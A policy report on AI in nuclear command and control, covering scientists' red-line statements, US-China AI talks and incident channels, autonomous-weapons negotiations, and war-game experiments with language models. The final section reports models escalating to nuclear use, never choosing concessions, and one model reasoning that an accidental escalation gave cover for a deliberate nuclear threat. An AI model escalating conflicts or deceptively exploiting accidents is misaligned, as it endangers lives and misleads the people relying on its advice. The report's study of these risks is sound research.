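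The letter asks governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. It doesn't mention nuclear command or autonomous weapons, and its list of risks refers only to "national and international security concerns." The specific proposals are in a Q&A on the campaign's website.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines divides red lines into limits on use, which govern what people and organizations may do with AI, and limits on behavior, which govern what AI systems can do. Its first example of an unacceptable use is giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons or make "critical command-and-control decisions." The second is weapons that kill people without meaningful human control. The rest are mostly civilian, such as mass surveillance, the manipulation of children, and systems that pretend to be human.

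The examples of unacceptable behavior are closer to the Beijing list. They include cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help developing weapons of mass destruction, and self-replication, for which the organizers cite the consensus of American and Chinese scientists. The organizers also want to prohibit systems that people cannot immediately switch off after losing control of them.

The organizers say the campaign does not focus on endorsing any particular red line, and that their answers may not reflect every signatory's views. They leave the exact definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone wants governments to agree on red lines, but weak evidence that they want one on nuclear command. Still, news reports at the launch gave nuclear arsenals and autonomous weapons as examples, so later signatories had reason to associate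 the campaign with both.

The organizers call the nuclear example a principle that the United States and China have already agreed on, but in the 2024 statement the two countries agreed only about the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Nuclear command has also received less attention in the campaign since then. The organizers held six workshops in six months and report that the same six subjects came up at every one: the development of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. Nuclear command is not listed separately, though participants may have discussed it together with autonomous weapons.

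### Limits on behavior and limits on use

The difference between the two kinds of limit becomes clear if one applies the Beijing lines and the Global Call's examples of unacceptable uses to the same cases:

| Case | Beijing red lines | Global Call's limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| A machine may launch nuclear weapons on its own alarm | Allowed | Forbidden |
| AI advises a president to retaliate after a false alarm | Allowed | Allowed, unless giving advice counts as a critical decision |
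| A drone selects and kills people without meaningful human control | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A language model helps a terrorist design a nuclear weapon | Forbidden | Not covered |
| A model copies itself without permission | Forbidden | Not covered |
| Military software attacks a foreign power grid without a human order | Forbidden, if the damage is serious | Not covered |

The Global Call does cover the last three cases, but through its limits on behavior.

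The Beijing lines would allow a machine to start a nuclear war. Such a machine need not copy itself or deceive anyone. It would not have seized power, because a government would have given it the authority, and it would not be helping anyone design a weapon, because the weapons would already exist.

The Beijing lines do affect armed forces in other ways. The weapons line refers to "actors" in general, so a government laboratory that used AI to design a better warhead might break it. The scientists do not say whether they intended this, and the nuclear-weapon states would be unlikely to accept such a restriction.

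The Beijing line on cyberattacks goes further than Sisson's rule in one respect, because it forbids AI systems that can carry out a seriously harmful attack alone. An army that developed such a system but always had a person start the attack would comply with Sisson's rule but violate the Beijing line.

Limits on a system's behavior are easier to test before anyone uses it. Researchers can check whether a model explains how to make a nerve agent or tries to copy itself to another computer. The organizers of the Global Call note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have internal policies that tie precautions to such dangerous capabilities.

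Such tests reveal little about nuclear command. A language model could pass every one of them, and a defense ministry could then connect it to a launch network. The model would be the same, but its new authority would make it dangerous. No laboratory test of the model could have detected that authority, so an inspector would have to examine the ministry.

Enforcement would also be different for nuclear command. The Beijing statement proposes denying developers access to global markets unless their countries meet international standards. That might deter a company that sells its models abroad, but countries don't sell their nuclear command systems. The Global Call describes national regulators that would license AI systems and punish violations, with an international body to verify compliance. To enforce a red line on nuclear launch, a regulator would have to punish its own country's armed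 forces or head of state.

The line between the two kinds of limit is not perfectly clear. For example, the Global Call lists the "uncontrolled release" of hacking agents under behavior, although releasing software is something people do. One could also rewrite a limit on use as a limit on capability.

### The Nobel assemblies in Chicago and Rome

Other scientists took up AI while discussing how to prevent nuclear war. In July 2025, about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts met at the University of Chicago, on the 80th anniversary of the first atomic test. Pugwash, an organization that scientists founded to work against nuclear weapons, was one of the hosts, and its *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* credits the idea for the meeting to two physics laureates, Brian Schmidt and David Gross. They discussed AI in nuclear command, along with missile defense, nuclear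 testing and the psychology of decisions in a crisis.

*The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) asks all nuclear-armed states to ensure "meaningful and enhanced human control and oversight" of nuclear command and control. This is broader than the 2024 statement. The signatories also want leaders to have more time to determine whether a warning is reliable.

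They point out that people are fallible too, and propose that at least two people take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. This would be a major change in the United States, where the president alone can decide. A second person might catch the leader's error in the false-alarm example, but two people who see the same misleading screen can easily make the same mistake.

A year later, more than 200 people met on the grounds of the Pope's summer residence outside Rome. Participants included Nobel laureates, nuclear researchers, religious leaders and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). They adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), which became known as the Rome Declaration.

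The paper says an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It also calls for an international treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, to maintain meaningful human control. A treaty would be legally binding, unlike the 2024 statement, and could apply to warning and advice as well as launch.

The declaration's weak point is the word "reckless," because no government will call its own modernization program reckless. Negotiators would have to specify, for example, whether AI may combine satellite and radar data or rank the president's options, and the declaration offers no test for deciding this. Karen Hallberg, Pugwash's secretary general, was more specific at the assembly. According to IPS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (2026), she warned against letting algorithms into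 command and control processes, including the analysis of satellite images and the interpretation of military situations. Heeding her warning would rule out much of what the United States, and perhaps China, is planning.

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly also wants nuclear states to carry out fail-safe reviews, which look for ways that AI could take over or manipulate their nuclear forces. It asks states to prevent cyber operations against nuclear command, whether or not they involve AI, a position closer to Jiang's than to Sisson's. It also asks them to abandon launch-on-warning, the policy of firing before incoming missiles land. Doing so would give leaders more time to decide.

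Of these texts, only the Rome Declaration covers both nuclear command and the behavior of advanced AI in its main document. It opposes fully automated self-improvement by AI unless people can monitor and stop it, much as the Beijing scientists did. It does not mention autonomous weapons, although Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* says speakers discussed them. The declaration also supports the UN scientific panel on AI, whose mandate excludes military matters, including the subject of the proposed treaty.

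Two weeks after the assembly, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders published an appeal, "Pacing the Frontier." They warned that they could be close to automating AI research and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control its pace. Clarke's account of the appeal does not mention nuclear weapons.

Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network called the Rome Declaration "a useful starting point" but thought its value would depend on whether governments turned its principles into rules and developers made the relevant systems transparent.

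### The red-lines workshop in London

In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in a closed session at the Athens Roundtable, a conference in London, to discuss which uses and abilities of AI nobody should permit. The session was one attempt to turn the Global Call into specific prohibitions. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* groups the results into seven areas, one of which covers lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation. The proposals had notable support but not full consensus.

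The participants worried that fast AI analysis could leave leaders too little time for meaningful oversight, so that AI would influence nuclear decisions even if it did not make them. They also feared that an AI system might misread an adversary's move and set off an automated response before anyone could stop it.

The red line they discussed was much narrower, prohibiting any AI system that can launch a nuclear weapon by itself. Like the 2024 statement, it would not cover AI used for warning or advice. The proposal bans systems based on what they can do, but whether software can launch a missile depends mostly on what people have connected it to.

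For conventional weapons, participants wanted explicit human confirmation before any lethal attack. They also proposed banning systems that cannot tell combatants from civilians or judge whether an attack is proportionate.

The experts doubted that anyone could verify such rules. An inspector who saw an officer approve a machine's recommendation could not tell whether the officer had examined it or was "rubber-stamping" it. Some participants preferred to work through the existing UN talks on autonomous weapons, while others feared that states there would block or dilute the rules. The Future Society gives practical recommendations for four of the seven areas, including child safety and loss of control, but not for military AI.

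### Who signed both kinds of statement

Hinton and Bengio both signed IDAIS statements and the Global Call. So did at least 11 other people featured on the campaign's website, including Russell, legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and former Irish president Mary Robinson. The table lists some of these people, along with one participant who is not among the Global Call's featured signatories.

| Person | Institution | IDAIS statements signed | Global Call |
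|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | University of Montreal | All four | Signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | University of Toronto | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | Signed |
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley | All four | Signed |
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua | All four | Signed |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Tsinghua | All four | Signed |
| Xue Lan | Tsinghua | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | Signed |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Oxford, Beijing, Venice | Signed |
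| Fu Ying | Tsinghua | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | Not featured |

At least four scholars from Chinese institutions signed the Global Call. All four have posts at Tsinghua University or the Chinese Academy of Sciences, both state institutions. The organizations that signed include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which co-hosted the 2024 meeting, and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Chinese scientists can evidently support a campaign that uses nuclear command as an example, at least when the letter itself doesn't mention it. But they make up a much smaller share of the signatories than in Beijing, where 13 of the 24 came from Chinese universities, companies and research institutes.

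There is less evidence for the Nobel assemblies. The Rome Declaration's published text does not list its signatories, and the organizers have since invited the public to sign it. The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) confirms that two peace laureates signed: Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and Denis Mukwege. Santos also signed the Global Call and helped organize the Chicago meeting. Maria Ressa, who also signed the Global Call and co-chairs the UN panel with Bengio, spoke at the signing ceremony, according to *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI* (Castellano Lubov, 2026).

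The accounts by Clarke, Castellano Lubov, IPS and Pugwash do not mention Hinton, Bengio or anyone from a Chinese institution, but they name only a small fraction of the participants, so some of these people may still have attended. The organizing committee that the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War lists for Chicago consists mainly of laureates and nuclear-policy experts, and includes no leading AI scientist or anyone from a Chinese institution.

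A Chinese scientist would have found the Chicago text harder to sign than the Global Call. The Chicago text urges China to begin talks immediately on its "rapidly expanding" nuclear arsenal, and Beijing had declined to continue such talks with Washington. But the text also asks the United States, Russia and China to forgo massive investments in missile defense, a step that would suit Beijing.

The scientists left out military AI even though they had contact with people who worked on it. Fu Ying's signatures are the clearest evidence. She led the Chinese side of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, where she discussed limits on AI-enabled weapons and targets, and later signed three IDAIS statements that include neither. The Berggruen Institute helped organize both that dialogue and the Venice meeting. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, which studies nuclear policy,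 also signed the Venice statement.

### The reasons on record

IDAIS's published accounts of its meetings do not explain why the scientists left out nuclear command. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement from the research organization FAR.AI, says the Beijing meeting was about the safe development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Bengio described the subject in the same terms. That focus helps explain why the list included self-replication and deception, but not why it omitted nuclear command, since a government could also put such an AI in a command center.

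The presence of Chinese officials does not settle the question either. The scientists wrote the Beijing statement on the first day and presented it on the second to senior officials, who "expressed enthusiasm." The scientists may have chosen subjects they expected officials to welcome, but the organizers don't say so.

The Global Call uses examples that its organizers thought could win broad international support, and describes red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which rivals can agree. Nuclear launch fits this reasoning well, because both presidents had already endorsed human control. The eight signatories whom the campaign quotes, including Bengio, Russell and Zeng, do not mention nuclear weapons in their comments.

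In Venice, the scientists asked states to treat AI safety as a field for cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition." They did not present this as a reason for their own choice of subjects, but leaving out nuclear command is consistent with it, since few subjects are closer to that competition.

The Rome assembly's organizers took the opposite view, arguing in their preparatory material that challenges such as AI and nuclear weapons "can no longer be understood or governed in isolation." Schmidt, who had helped start the Chicago assembly, said afterward that bringing the different groups together had "clarified the risk."

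## What governments did after the 2024 statement

When Donald Trump took office in January 2025, he had not promised to uphold what Biden and Xi had affirmed in Lima. He met Xi in South Korea later that year, then in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In Washington they agreed on an official AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump's treasury secretary said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government has publicly withdrawn the 2024 commitment, but their accounts of what was said about AI in Washington and Shenzhen don't include the nuclear wording.

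### From Beijing to New York

At the Beijing summit, Trump and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Nuclear specialists use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side has a reason to strike first, even in a crisis, but the two leaders apparently meant something much broader. Xi later explained the new label as a relationship based mainly on cooperation, with limited competition and managed differences, and he applied it to trade as much as to security.

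Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning an AI dialogue. Asia Times reported that protecting intellectual property and managing the risks of frontier models were likely to top the September agenda. Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. The commentators also predicted tighter American controls.

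Shortly before the Washington summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Americans proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Bessent's reason, quoted by Lonergan, was that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency."

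Bessent and He mainly negotiate about trade, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) linked the AI talks to their economic consultations. In 2024, much of the contact before Lima went through Jake Sullivan and Wang Yi, who handled security and foreign policy. The change in negotiators probably helped the two governments reach an agreement, since Bessent and He were already meeting regularly, but neither man runs armed forces or nuclear policy.

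### What each government announced in September

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's state visit announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange to take place by November 2026. It also announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." China confirmed all of this within a day in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

The two governments used different names for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Xinhua's English reports kept "artificial intelligence." Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. If officials read the channel's name that way, the channel would not cover faults in simpler software,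 such as programs that recognize missile launches. The White House evidently means AI in general, so this reading is unlikely, but a precise definition would rule it out.

Xi's remarks come closest to the 2024 statement. According to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he said the two countries should jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that "AI must be kept under human control." He also wanted them to draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other, which was probably a complaint about American technology restrictions. The passage does not mention nuclear weapons or armed forces.

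Lonergan compares both governments' texts with the Lima wording and considers Xi's sentence on human control an echo of it. Both use the same phrase, but the Lima statement applies it to the decision to use nuclear weapons, while Xi, in Washington, applied it to AI. A simple switch that launched a country's missiles when sensors registered a nuclear explosion would, on most readings, break the Lima commitment, but Xi's sentence would not apply because the switch is not AI. A commercial AI model that escaped its developer's control and copied itself across the internet would be exactly what Xi warned against, but it would have nothing to do with the Lima statement.

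An AI system that launched nuclear weapons by itself would violate both principles. A system that gave a president bad advice might violate neither.

The sentence also has a weaker status than the 2024 one, because the Chinese ministry attributes it to Xi alone. In Lima, both governments reported that both presidents had endorsed the nuclear principle. The American provisions on AI that Stan and Lonergan quote contain no equivalent.

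US officials also wanted to limit what the dialogue could become. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control," according to Stan. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. China wants the United Nations at the center of AI governance, so the two governments entered the dialogue with opposite hopes for it.

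### What would count as an incident

The governments have not explained when either should use the new channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough and what the two sides would tell each other. Bessent later said that either country should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that no public statement identifies who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

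Bessent's description fits a commercial model that breaks into a foreign company's network. It fits less well if a defense ministry's cyber software does the same, and even less well if AI in a warning system reports missiles that do not exist. The original American proposal covered incidents that could affect national security, which would include both military cases. The published agreement does not make clear whether it kept that scope.

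A more exact precedent is a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each agreed to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference with those systems, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. An officer could recognize such an event when it happened. A similar clause for AI might require a country to give notice when its software enters the other's military network without authorization. The clause would have to apply even if the country giving notice did not yet know why this had happened.

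The definition matters because governments will not always want to report. Suppose an American AI system intrudes on a Chinese network by mistake. If Washington expects Beijing to notice, it has a strong reason to call first, because silence would look like guilt. If it expects the intrusion to go unnoticed, calling would mean admitting fault and revealing a weakness for no benefit. Governments would therefore use a voluntary channel mostly to report incidents that the other side had already detected or soon would. Those incidents are more dangerous in a crisis, because nobody retaliates for an intrusion they have not seen. But the two countries would learn little from each other's undetected failures.

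The two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Nuclear cases may belong in the military channel, but an officer with a malfunctioning AI system would then have to choose between that channel and the AI channel, perhaps within minutes. The governments have not said how the two would connect. Jiang's proposed military hotline for AI incidents would combine them. Beijing has a record of not answering calls, which is a reason to doubt any of these arrangements, and the AI channel has not yet had a public test.

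### Confidence-building or arms control

Lonergan argues that people should not judge the September measures as arms control. By the standards of a treaty they achieve almost nothing, because they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power between the two, and they include no verification or enforcement.

Lonergan thinks it is more useful to treat them as confidence-building measures, which could reduce the chance that an accident or misunderstanding escalates, even while both countries keep building the weapons that worry them. The United States and the Soviet Union used such measures during the Cold War. She thinks that history can help in judging the prospects for AI, although today's geopolitics and the nature of the technology create new difficulties as well as opportunities.

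Her argument rests on a tradeoff she sees in both governments. Each expects AI to bring large military advantages and wants to win. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins," and China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. Both also fear some of the consequences, particularly for nuclear decisions. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China listed strategic miscalculation and escalating conflicts among the dangers. A measure that improves communication without slowing either side down lets both governments address these fears while they continue to compete.

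Lonergan notes that Beijing also regards AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule, so "AI risk" has a broader meaning for Chinese officials than for Americans. In talks on AI risk, the two sides could spend a long time on political content before they reached missile warning.

Her classification works well for the incident channel, which would give each side information it lacked, but less well for promises of human control. The Lima sentence is voluntary and nonbinding, but it gives neither side information about how the other's president would receive a warning. Like arms control, it sets a standard of conduct, but it lacks arms control's means of checking compliance. The dialogue could give each government some reason to believe the other's promise if both used it to describe, in general terms, where people review the output of AI in their nuclear systems. Neither government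 has publicly put this on the agenda.

Setting the standard so low is also risky. If nobody expects a confidence-building measure to limit anything, officials can cite a meeting as proof of success. A better test would be whether either government ever sends an alert and whether the other answers it.

### The exchange due by November

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York what he expected from the next summit. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), in The Straits Times, summarized his plans as shared testing methods and a direct alert channel. The fuller text in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) shows that he wanted to exchange practices for evaluating advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command." He said the dialogue should prevent a misunderstanding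 between the two systems.

This agenda resembles the modest technical exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, recommended. It also resembles Kahl's idea of sharing principles for testing military AI, but Bessent was talking about models that companies release. Armed forces do not release their warning software, and they may adapt a commercial model long after its developer has tested it.

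A week later, EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming. Trump and Xi then met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and discussed AI. It is unclear whether their conversation was the promised exchange or officials held a separate session. Bessent had said the meeting would "advance" the dialogue. Neither his later account of the meeting nor China's mentions a dialogue session, its participants or an agreed text.

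The accounts of what the leaders said are brief, and they differ. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control." The article mentions no agreement on military AI.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi favored "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulations meant to control AI and would not allow them.

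The most specific claim came from Bessent, who told CNBC the day after the summit that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports on the interview, in which he ranked the agreement among the trip's main achievements.

### What Bessent's version would require

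If both governments confirmed it, the Shenzhen understanding would cover far more than nuclear weapons. However, Bessent described its scope in two ways. He first referred to "any military decisions." He then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions," and later that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human.

The first version would require a person to take part in every military decision that AI makes, including countless small ones such as whether to jam a signal or move a drone. That would rule out many automatic defenses. The second would exempt small decisions and apply to something like an invasion or a large missile strike, which no government is likely to leave to a machine anyway. It might allow a drone to pick a single target by itself, which the first version might forbid.

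"Involved" is also weaker than "control." An officer who only approves a machine's target list is certainly involved, and an engineer who switched the system on that morning might be too. Jiang fears that automated cyber defenses could set off an exchange nobody ordered, but such defenses would probably comply with the narrower version, because blocking an intruder is not a major operation.

The four statements on human control compare as follows:

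| Occasion | Who reported it | What humans should control or join | Nuclear weapons named | Confirmed by the other government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Both governments | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Washington, September 2026 | China | AI in general | No | Not in the American provisions on AI |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China | AI in general | No | Partly, by Trump's "minimum guardrails" |
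| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent | Any military decisions, or only major actions | No | Not in Xinhua's account |

Both of Bessent's versions would cover a major nuclear strike, so the Shenzhen understanding could reinforce the Lima commitment. But the evidence for it is much weaker. In 2024, a foreign ministry spokesperson in Beijing published nearly the same nuclear sentence as the White House. This time, the only evidence of the military agreement is the account of one American official, who is not responsible for the armed forces. Perhaps Xi made a general remark about human control and Bessent applied it to military decisions. Or the two presidents may have discussed the subject directly and Beijing chose not to publicize it, as it had played down the passage on military AI after Lima. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) observed nine days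 after the summit that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. The competition continued that week. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. In the CNBC interview, Bessent called American technological leadership the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyber operations.

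Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Xinhua reported that they agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship of strategic stability. The plan would be an obvious place to state both the nuclear principle and the military one, in text that both governments publish.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The United States and China's longest-running negotiations on military AI outside their bilateral meetings have been in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts there has worked on lethal autonomous weapons since 2017. Its mandate for 2024–26 was to draft elements of an agreement by consensus, without deciding whether the result should be legally binding. The consensus rule allows any participant, including the United States and China, to block a draft.

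The group met for ten days in 2025 and went through a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. Bruun and colleagues describe growing support for two tiers of rules. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the laws of war, and the second would place limits and requirements on all others. Governments still disagreed about which weapons belonged in which tier.

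Governments made more progress on human control. Some had argued for years that the law requires "meaningful human control," while others thought the necessary human role depends on how an armed force uses a weapon. Most governments accepted in den Bosch's proposed wording, "context-appropriate human control and judgment," which allows a ship's missile defense on the open sea to act with less supervision than a drone over a city.

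Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that existing humanitarian law already requires human control and judgment, at least implicitly. The United States replied that human control and judgment were useful guidance for obeying the law but not legal requirements in themselves. India and Israel had other reservations, asking whether people would have to exercise such control during design and deployment as well as use.

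This dispute helps explain how Bessent could announce that humans would always take part in military decisions while American diplomats resisted a legal rule requiring this. A political understanding between two presidents leaves each country to judge its own conduct, whereas under a treaty other states could accuse it of breaking the law, and courts might eventually interpret the wording.

In September 2025, Brazil declared on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate from the draft. The 42 included two nuclear powers, France and Pakistan, but not the United States or China. Other governments considered existing law sufficient and wanted to keep discussing how to apply it.

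The General Assembly offered a way around the veto because it can adopt resolutions by majority vote. In May 2025 it held two days of consultations in New York, where 96 states took part and the UN secretary-general called for a binding treaty. That December it adopted its third resolution on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Bruun and colleagues, most states still considered Geneva the most suitable place for these talks, at least for now, and saw the New York consultations as a complement. But if the Geneva experts failed, governments could move the subject to New York or negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions.

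At the end of 2025, Bruun and colleagues thought it was unclear whether the experts would agree before their mandate ended in 2026. But the experts' draft was far more detailed than anything Trump and Xi have announced, with separate sections on prohibitions, compliance with humanitarian law, and accountability.

The Geneva talks cover a narrower subject than military AI, though, and even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not affect missile-warning software.

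Governments have begun to discuss such uses separately. The UN secretary-general published a first report on AI in the military domain in 2025, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on it in 2026. The summits on responsible military AI also continued, although the organizers moved the third from September 2025 to February 2026. The previous summit, in Seoul, had produced the 2024 text that China did not adopt. Bruun and colleagues judged that many of these discussions were still exploratory. Participants were agreeing on terms and listing their concerns, but had few concrete measures to address them.

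### Human control in words and in practice

The United States and China appear to have kept adding AI to nuclear and nuclear-related systems while diplomats discussed human control over nuclear use. Lora Saalman, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote in February 2026 that this principle was an important point of convergence. AsiaOne reports that she also saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into these systems.

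Her two findings are compatible, because the Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The spread of AI into those systems is therefore not evidence that either country broke the commitment. Neither country had announced a plan to give up human authority over launch, so keeping it is not evidence of restraint. But more now depends on the person at the end of the process, because adding software between the sensor and the president creates more places for an error that the president cannot see.

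Saalman's "signs" are also an outsider's inference about secret programs. They are consistent with General Cotton's testimony that the United States would use AI to speed up nuclear decision-making. China has said less about its own plans.

China has been more willing to discuss American military uses of AI than its own. In March 2026, Chinese defense ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin responded to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted access to American companies' AI, the demand at the center of its dispute with Anthropic. He objected to "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions" and to giving algorithms power over life and death. He warned that the world shown in the film *The Terminator* could one day become real, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* (2026).

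The first of those objections goes beyond the Lima statement, because AI can influence a decision without making it. If China applied the same standard to nuclear command, it would have to consider its own warning and decision-support software as well as the final order. Jiang Bin did not propose such a rule, and the word "excessively" would let each government decide how much influence was too much. Still, a Chinese official has publicly treated AI's influence on commanders as a danger, and American negotiators could ask whether Beijing would accept limits on it.

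He also used the statement to attack the United States politically, accusing it of seeking absolute military dominance through AI, and repeated China's position that all relevant weapons must remain under human control. In June, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, was more diplomatic in Geneva, saying that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation. Beijing also maintains that governments should not use AI safety as a pretext for technological barriers.

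Other Chinese officials have drawn a different lesson from the same American operations. In September, shortly before the New York talks, State Security Minister Chen Yixin argued in an official publication that AI was transforming warfare. According to AsiaOne, he cited the AI-directed strikes in the war with Iran as evidence that the technology was now central to combat. If Chinese commanders agree with him, they have a strong reason to want similar systems.

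## Experiments on AI advice in nuclear and military decisions

SIPRI (2026) relied heavily on technical journals, news stories and industry reports to survey AI in Chinese, Indian and American nuclear systems, because the governments have not made their positions clear. RSIS describes both Washington and Beijing as opaque on the subject and attributes this to a rivalry in which strategic advantage comes before stability. Scientists might conclude from this that they cannot study military AI openly, and so leave it off their lists of cooperation areas.

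Researchers have published experiments on whether commercial language models recommend nuclear threats and whether people accept wrong advice from a machine. These experiments don't require access to secrets, though studying some other questions does, since no civilian can test a country's missile-warning software.

### The first war games with language models

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put language models in charge of invented nations in a 14-turn simulation. They varied the model and the opening situation, and scored the severity of each nation's actions. Escalation scores rose for every model at some stage, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. The increases were often sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Because the models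 acted alone, the experiment cannot show what a human commander would have done with their advice.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national-security experts and language models responded to the same fictional crisis, in which Chinese bombers enter Taiwan's air defense zone and the United States promises the island new missiles. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario.

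The researchers told the models to imitate a team of human players as accurately as possible, so the gap in this comparison measures how badly the models predicted the experts. A model asked for its own advice might have answered differently. The exercise also had no nuclear options.

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) used a similar Taiwan scenario and let models answer in their own words. Rewording the prompt, or rerunning the same prompt, changed the models' decisions.

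### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

A more elaborate game followed in February 2026. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. The models played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

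At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice without choosing it. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession to the opponent.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Payne scored actions on a scale that the models could not see, with the first use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and all-out war at 1,000. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's highest action had a median score of 175, and it lost every game against another model. With a deadline, the median rose to 900 and it won six of eight games. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the only cause. Still, tests without deadlines would have made GPT-5.2 seem restrained.

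The game also included accidents, which gave each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of being one to three steps more severe than the player intended. Over ten such actions, the chance of at least one accident is about 40% at the 5% rate and about 80% at the 15% rate. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened when an accident escalated a less severe action it had chosen.

Only the player responsible for an accidental action knew that it was accidental. In several games, Claude, in its written reasoning, treated its own accident as useful cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. Jiang's proposed hotline is based on the opposite assumption, that a government whose system malfunctions will want the other side to know.

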